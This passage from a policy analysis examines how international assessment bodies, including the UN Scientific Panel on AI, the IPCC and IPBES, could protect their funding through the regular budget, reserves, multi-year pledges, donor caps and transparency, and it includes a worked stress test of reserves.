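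That would be a serious drawback for a body that assesses evidence for the whole world. The body could avoid it by using the UN scale, under which a poor country might pay $50 or $500, but it would then depend on the United States and China for 42 per cent of its income.

### Could the UN Panel go on the regular budget?

The General Assembly could pay for the UN Panel from the regular budget if enough governments wanted it to. The Assembly approves the UN's posts and money through its Fifth Committee, as a recent resolution reaffirmed (UN General Assembly, 2026). The Secretary-General usually proposes a budget in October and the Assembly approves it by the end of December. For the Panel, governments would have to approve new posts and a travel budget, beyond the "existing resources" they offered in 2025.

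The cost is not a serious obstacle. Even $5 million a year, probably more than the Panel needs, would be 0.14 per cent of the regular budget. The American share would be $1.1 million, compared with the $1.312 billion the United States still owed in September.

Political agreement would be harder to reach. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, so it would be paying the largest share of the costs of a body it opposed. It cannot veto the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, but the United Nations says the Fifth Committee has a long tradition of consensus. Other governments might be unwilling to break with that tradition for a small panel, especially while they wait for the United States to pay its debts.

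The Panel would also be asking for posts while the UN is cutting them elsewhere, though the request might still succeed. The UN's 2026 budget proposal sought additional resources for ODET, the office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, while shrinking the overall budget. But more staff for ODET would not give the Panel its own budget, because ODET would still decide how much time those staff spend on the Panel.

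The best opportunity to add the Panel to the budget will come in the Assembly's session that opens in September 2027. Governments may then review the Panel's future, and will have to settle the 2028 budget and a new scale, because the current one expires at the end of 2027. Having all three decisions in the same few months would make it easy to add the Panel, but also easy for a government unhappy about its share to use the Panel as a bargaining chip.

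In return, governments would gain some influence over the Panel. The Fifth Committee would review the Panel's budget and posts every year, and a hostile delegation could question whether it needed an editor or a second in-person meeting. Richer countries opposed this kind of channel for government influence when the Panel was set up. It would be less secretive than pressure from a single donor, because 193 governments would be present.

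In February 2026 Guterres was "strongly confident" that governments would change the UN's financial rules, and by July they had. But the UN could not count on the member that owed the most to pay. A Panel funded entirely from the regular budget would therefore have depended most on a contributor that had not chosen to support it, instead of on the four donors that had.

It would be better to put a few secretariat posts on the regular budget and leave travel and meetings to donors. The Panel would then have some staff whose jobs do not depend on the next donation. Donors could still pay for an extra meeting without waiting for the Fifth Committee, and another UN cash shortage would not cancel all the authors' travel at once.

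## How can a body that lives on voluntary money protect itself?

Savings and signed pledges that end in different years best protect a body that depends on voluntary money against the loss of a donor. Most other safeguards limit what donors can do with their money and help little when a donor leaves.

The table lists nine safeguards. None of them works against every kind of pressure.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
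|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Paying for a chosen output | Threats to leave, blocked budgets |
| Limits on earmarking | Buying a place on the agenda | Threats to leave, gifts outside the fund |
| Multi-year pledges | Leaving suddenly | Late payment, pressure before renewal |
| Scheduled replenishment rounds | Keeping a body in doubt every year | Several donors cutting at once |
| Cap on any donor's share | Dominance by one donor | Conditions on money below the cap |
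| Cash reserve | Threats to leave, late payment | Earmarking, blocked budgets |
| Endowment | Threats to leave | Conditions set by the founding donors |
| Publishing amounts and conditions | Secret deals | Influence exerted in the open |
| Secretariat separate from the donor | Pressure through staff's jobs | Pressure through the budget, the new employer's own interests |

### Pooling and limits on earmarking

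IPBES, the biodiversity panel, pools its donors' money and bans most earmarking. It states on its web page *Donors* that no contribution "shall orient the work of the Platform". Nobody seems to have tested whether the rule has worked.

The rule has not brought in enough money. According to IISD, pledges in March 2017 were so low that governments adopted a budget with no money to start any of the waiting assessments. IPBES needed relatively little, and IDDRI estimated that €3 million would cover most of its needs for 2018. If IPBES had been more willing to accept earmarked money, a government that cared about one of the waiting topics might have paid for that assessment. IPBES would then have produced one more assessment, but a government with the money to pay for it would have chosen the subject.

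Pooling also spreads a loss across the whole programme. When NASA ended its contract for IPCC support staff, one working group lost half its team. IPBES lost its American money too, but its three ongoing assessments continued. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) records that the IPBES chair, David Obura, asked members for another $2.5 million a year. France offered an extra €300,000, Japan pledged $200,000 and the United Kingdom pledged £500,000, less than half what it had given in 2025. At that meeting, governments decided not to commission a new assessment, partly because of the finances.

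Governments can still collectively control a pooled fund. *Follow the Money*, a chapter on treaty secretariats, describes budget decisions as one of the main ways states control what secretariats work on. IPBES adopts its budget by consensus, so a single government could block it, as one could at the IPCC. But if money runs short after the budget is adopted, the head of the secretariat can cut spending with the Bureau's approval, without waiting for all the members to meet.

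Strict limits on earmarking are hard to keep. *Resource Mobilisation Part 2* (2015), a paper for GCERF, a fund that works against violent extremism, warned that earmarked gifts take longer to negotiate and need more staff time. But because such gifts were common, it advised weighing that burden against the money.

The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, relies mainly on pooled money but accepts some earmarked donations. For 2026–2028 its board set aside $260 million for special projects such as wider access to new health products. Private donors had earmarked another $306 million for the same purpose (Global Fund, 2026), which was more than half of the total.

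### Pledges and replenishment rounds

A pledge protects a body only if the donor pays it. The Global Agriculture and Food Security Program (GAFSP), a trust fund for farming in poor countries, treats a pledge as a statement of intent until both sides sign an agreement. By February 2017, its donors had paid $1,237 million of the $1,297 million they had promised in signed agreements, or 95 per cent, according to GAFSP (2017).

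According to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*, the United States pledged $6 billion to the Global Fund for 2023–2025 but had paid only $3.12 billion by late 2025, although Congress had approved the money. Comparing pledges with signed agreements probably makes the agreements look more reliable than they are, because donors may sign only when they are ready to pay.

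A donor has less leverage while a signed pledge lasts. The pressure returns as renewal approaches, but a three-year pledge gives a secretariat enough time to write a whole report. France's four equal payments to the IPCC after the first American halt show that some governments can commit this far ahead. In October 2025 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, asked members for "predictable multi-year funding" (IPCC, 2026). Four months later, Japan and Britain pledged money to IPBES for 2026 only.

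In replenishment rounds, donors pledge together every few years for the same period, so the organisation knows roughly what it can spend before it makes plans. The Global Fund sought $18 billion for 2026–2028 and raised $12.64 billion, or 70 per cent. Its board allocated $10.78 billion to countries, making the cuts before the new grants began. The Global Fund had also missed an $18 billion target in 2022, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*, but leftover pandemic money allowed it to invest about that much anyway.

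WHO has also held an investment round, for 2025 to 2028. It had raised $1.7 billion before governments promised at least $210 million more in May 2025 (UN News, 2025). That month, WHO had secured 60 per cent of its base budget for the next two years (Chakamba, 2025). It was in a better position than the IPCC, but still had to find the other 40 per cent.

Pledging rounds do not stop donors from cutting at the same time, and may make it easier, because each government can see what the others are giving. Britain pledged 24 per cent less to the Global Fund than its average payment over the previous three rounds, Canada 9 per cent less and Germany 4 per cent less.

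No international assessment body seems to hold replenishment rounds. A body could ask for three-year pledges at one of its regular meetings, since a budget of a few million dollars is too small to justify a pledging summit.

### A cap on any donor's share

The best-documented cap on a voluntary donor is self-imposed. American law has barred the United States from giving more than 33 per cent of all contributions to the Global Fund, so that other donors would give more. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* lists the cap among the time-limited parts of the law.

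The cap held back nearly $88 million in the 2004 financial year, according to *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria* (Salaam-Blyther, 2008). The United States released the money at the end of the calendar year, once other donors had given enough to match it. Supporters said the cap had encouraged those donors to give. Critics replied that it had mostly caused a delay, because the American financial year ends three months before the Global Fund's. Both could be right, and the other donors might have given more to a new and growing fund even without a cap.

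The cap may now cost the Global Fund money. The United States pledged $4.6 billion for 2026–2028. If the final total of $12.64 billion includes that pledge in full, other donors promised about $8.0 billion, and the cap would limit the American contribution to about $4.0 billion. The Fund would receive the remaining $0.6 billion only if other donors gave more.

A donor below the cap can still set conditions. For 2008, Congress ordered the government to withhold 20 per cent of the American contribution to the Global Fund until the Fund met a list of demands, including a fully working inspector general whose reports the public could read. These demands were reasonable, but a donor could use the same method to impose unreasonable ones.

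No assessment body that depends on voluntary money seems to cap what a single donor may give. The IPBES limit applies to private donors as a group, and the UN scale's 22 per cent ceiling applies to compulsory contributions.

### Reserves and endowments

IPBES must keep a reserve of 10 per cent of its average annual budget, which is about five weeks' spending. That is enough to pay salaries until a late contribution arrives, but far too little to replace a large donor. An older version of the IPCC's financial rules also provided for a reserve to cover temporary shortages, and let the members decide its size.

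The IPCC's savings were far larger than that by 2025, and they have worked better than any other safeguard here because they have largely replaced the missing American money. If the IPCC ran them down to CHF 5 million, it would need contributions to rise by 52 per cent from their 2025 level, rather than 116 per cent, to pay for its planned work through 2029. But savings could not help when members failed to approve a budget.

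An endowment is a sum that a body invests permanently and whose returns it lives on. It would remove the threat of donors withdrawing their funding, since they would already have handed over the money. There does not seem to be a documented case of an international assessment body living on an endowment, and the IPBES rules do not list one among the panel's resources.

The main obstacle to an endowment is its size. A panel that costs $5 million a year and spends 4 per cent of its endowment annually would need $125 million up front, or 25 times its annual budget. It would need more if it invested very cautiously. The Global Agriculture and Food Security Program earned 0.28 per cent on its cash in the first two months of 2017, which is about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate the panel would need almost $300 million.

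A smaller endowment could pay for the core staff. At 4 per cent, $25 million would provide $1 million a year, enough for a few permanent posts. A foundation could give that much, but it might want to write its own priorities into the founding documents, where later members could find them hard to change.

### Open accounts and a separate secretariat

The UNFCCC publishes what each donor pays into its fund for extra projects, so anyone can quickly calculate how concentrated the funding is. In the first half of 2026, Bloomberg Philanthropies gave 38 per cent of the $31.5 million, and the effective number of donors was 4.2. Nobody outside the UN can calculate these figures for the UN Panel, because the amounts its donors give are not public.

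The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Special Voluntary Trust Fund for Contributions in Support of Additional Approved Activities* (2026) also lists each country's pledges, payments and unpaid amounts, so readers can see which countries are late. Belgium, for example, had an unpaid pledge of $34,992 at the end of 2025 and had paid it by the end of May 2026. WHO publishes an annual list of more than 30 pages, *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2025* (2026).

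The conditions donors set are harder to find than the amounts they give. The UNFCCC's list gives one total per donor, so it does not show what conditions, if any, Bloomberg Philanthropies set. In-kind support is often missing too. At the October 2025 meeting, IPCC members asked for fuller tables that include the staff governments provide to technical support units.

A body that publishes its funding sources lets journalists and other governments question them, though this does not prevent donors from influencing it. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September 2026 after Byline Times reported on the UN Panel's ties to private donors.

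Separating the secretariat from the donor protects the staff more directly. Germany pays for the IPBES secretariat's premises in Bonn and is one of its main cash donors, but UNEP is responsible for the accounts. At the IPCC, the American support staff lost their contract when the United States withdrew its support in 2025, while the secretariat, housed by WMO, carried on. Separation can therefore keep people in their jobs, but whether it changes what they write is unknown.

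### A stress test

Suppose a panel costs $5 million a year and has six months' spending, $2.5 million, in reserve. Five donors supply 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of its money. If the largest leaves and nobody replaces it, the panel is short of $2 million a year. The reserve then lasts:

12 months × $2.5 million / $2 million = 15 months

The table repeats the calculation for other departures, and for a panel with the same budget and reserve but ten equal donors.

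| Donors | What happens | Gap per year | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unequal | Largest leaves | $2.0 million | 15 months |
| Five unequal | Two largest leave | $3.25 million | 9 months |
| Five unequal | Three largest leave | $4.0 million | 7.5 months |
| Ten equal | One leaves | $0.5 million | 5 years |
| Ten equal | Two leave | $1.0 million | 2.5 years |
| Ten equal | Four leave | $2.0 million | 15 months |
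| Either | Every donor cuts by 70% | $3.5 million | 9 months |

Having ten equal donors helps a panel a great deal if each donor decides separately. If four leave together, the panel loses as much as it would if a single donor that paid 40 per cent of the budget left. If all ten cut their contributions by the same proportion, the number of donors makes no difference.

A general cut of 70 per cent is severe but has a recent parallel. Public pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Assessments cost far less than climate aid and may be easier to spare from cuts, but they often depend on the same governments for money.

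Three-year pledges delay a funding cut, and the length of the delay depends on when they end. The next table shows what would happen if every donor decided to cut its contribution by 70 per cent but kept paying in full until its current pledge ran out.

| Type of pledge | Reserve runs out after |
|---|---|
| Yearly gifts, all due for renewal now | 9 months |
| Three-year pledges, all about to end | 9 months |
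| Three-year pledges, a third of the money due for renewal now and another third each year | 19 months |
| Three-year pledges, all just signed | 45 months |

If all the pledges run for the same three years, the panel's safety depends on luck. Staggering them rules out the worst outcome, but also the best one. If a third of the money came up for renewal each year, the gap would be about $1.2 million in the first year and $2.3 million in the second, and the panel would have more than a year and a half to find new donors or plan a smaller report. A replenishment round removes this protection by making all the pledges end together.

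These figures assume that donors pay what they pledge. If the 40 per cent donor pledged $6 million over three years and paid only 52 per cent of it, as the United States had done at the Global Fund, the panel would be $2.88 million short, which is more than its reserve.

Closing a panel also costs money, so it cannot safely spend its whole reserve. The IPCC's closing-down reserve of CHF 5 million equals nearly seven months of the spending it expected in 2026. If the imaginary panel needed the same proportion, its six-month reserve would not cover the closure, though a small panel with few permanent staff would probably need less. With a full year's spending in reserve, the imaginary panel could set aside the IPCC's proportion and still replace its largest donor's contributions for 13 months.

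The panel could also cut its spending. If it saved $1 million a year by meeting online, the original reserve would last 30 months instead of 15 after the largest donor left. The cuts would probably fall mostly on people from poorer countries, as they would at the IPCC.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

A cap on each donor's share can reduce a panel's income almost as much as a donor's departure. Under a cap of 25 per cent, the two largest donors in the example could together supply at most half of the panel's income. The other three give $1.75 million, so the total could not exceed $3.5 million. The panel would lose $1.5 million a year to guard against a possible loss of $2 million.

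A cap of one third would be less harmful. The largest donor could still give $1.5 million, and the budget would fall to $4.5 million. The panel could put the donor's other $0.5 million in the reserve, which would reach $3.5 million after two years. If the donor then left, the reserve could replace its $1.5 million a year for 28 months. This would limit the panel's dependence without turning money away, although the donor might ask why part of its contribution was not being spent.

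Friends of the Global Fight's *Maintaining the U.S. Share to the Global Fund is Good Policy* similarly estimated that lowering the cap on the American share to 25 per cent could leave the Global Fund $2.3 billion short. The group campaigns for American support for the fund, so this is probably not a cautious estimate. The paper also points out that a smaller American offer would give other governments less reason to add matching money.

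Limits on earmarking can also put donors off. Spain, which tied its €3 million for ODET to Valencia, might well have given less to a fund that could spend the money anywhere. Nobody seems to have measured how much money assessment bodies lose this way.

A body can publicly credit its donors without giving them control over its work. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office requires the Digital Cooperation Fund, which discourages earmarking, to name individual contributors in all its reports on results. A minister can then point to a report that the country helped pay for, though this is less useful to a minister who wants a named project to open.

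A government can pledge money for several years, but its parliament may have to approve each year's payment. A parliament can also provide more than the government requests. The American administration asked for $1.3 billion for the Global Fund for 2004 to 2008, and Congress provided about $3 billion. Payments can fall behind even after a parliament has approved the money, as happened with the United States' pledge for 2023–2025.

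Reserves can make a body look as if it needs less help, as the IPCC may have found in 2025. The body can reduce this risk by getting its members to agree on a target and purpose for the reserve before the money builds up. A finance ministry can then see that the savings are planned.

### Proposals for AI panels

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to have pooled funding and a firewall around its scientific work. They also want it to publish the amounts and conditions of its funding and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They note that the Panel cannot make all of these changes itself, because member states and the UN secretariat set the rules on funding.

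Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed an elected council of 40 states in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, four months before the General Assembly created the Panel. The council would advise on the budget or approve it. If it could not reach consensus, it would decide by a two-thirds majority, so at least 14 governments would have had to object to block a budget, whereas one can be enough at the IPCC.

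The same council would have approved the choice of experts and could have changed the wording of the annual report, also by a two-thirds majority. A group of 27 governments would therefore have had power over the Panel's money, members and text. That is a lot of power to grant to avoid a blocked budget, and a council that controlled only the budget would have been safer. The Assembly chose a design in which no group of states votes on the Panel's budget.

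Morse and colleagues also suggested that four institutions lend their resources to the Panel's working groups. The UK's AI Security Institute would have supported the group on capabilities and risks, and three UN agencies would have supported the others. This would have spread the cost, so that one institution's withdrawal could not stop all the work. But each institution would have supported the topic closest to its own work, which is similar to earmarking.

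Neither proposal includes the two protections that matter most in the stress test, a reserve and multi-year pledges. Both protections would be cheap for an AI assessment. If the UN Panel costs about as much as an edition of the International AI Safety Report, perhaps £1.4 million, a reserve covering one year would cost less than Spain gave to ODET. For the International AI Safety Report, the British government could replace ten-month contracts with a three-year one.

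Donors who hesitate to sign long agreements with the UN Panel before the Assembly's review might prefer to pay into a reserve with a refund clause. The IPBES trust fund has such a clause. If members close the fund, contributors will get back their share of the uncommitted money that remains after closing costs. Under the same terms, donors to the UN Panel's reserve would lose little if governments ended the Panel.
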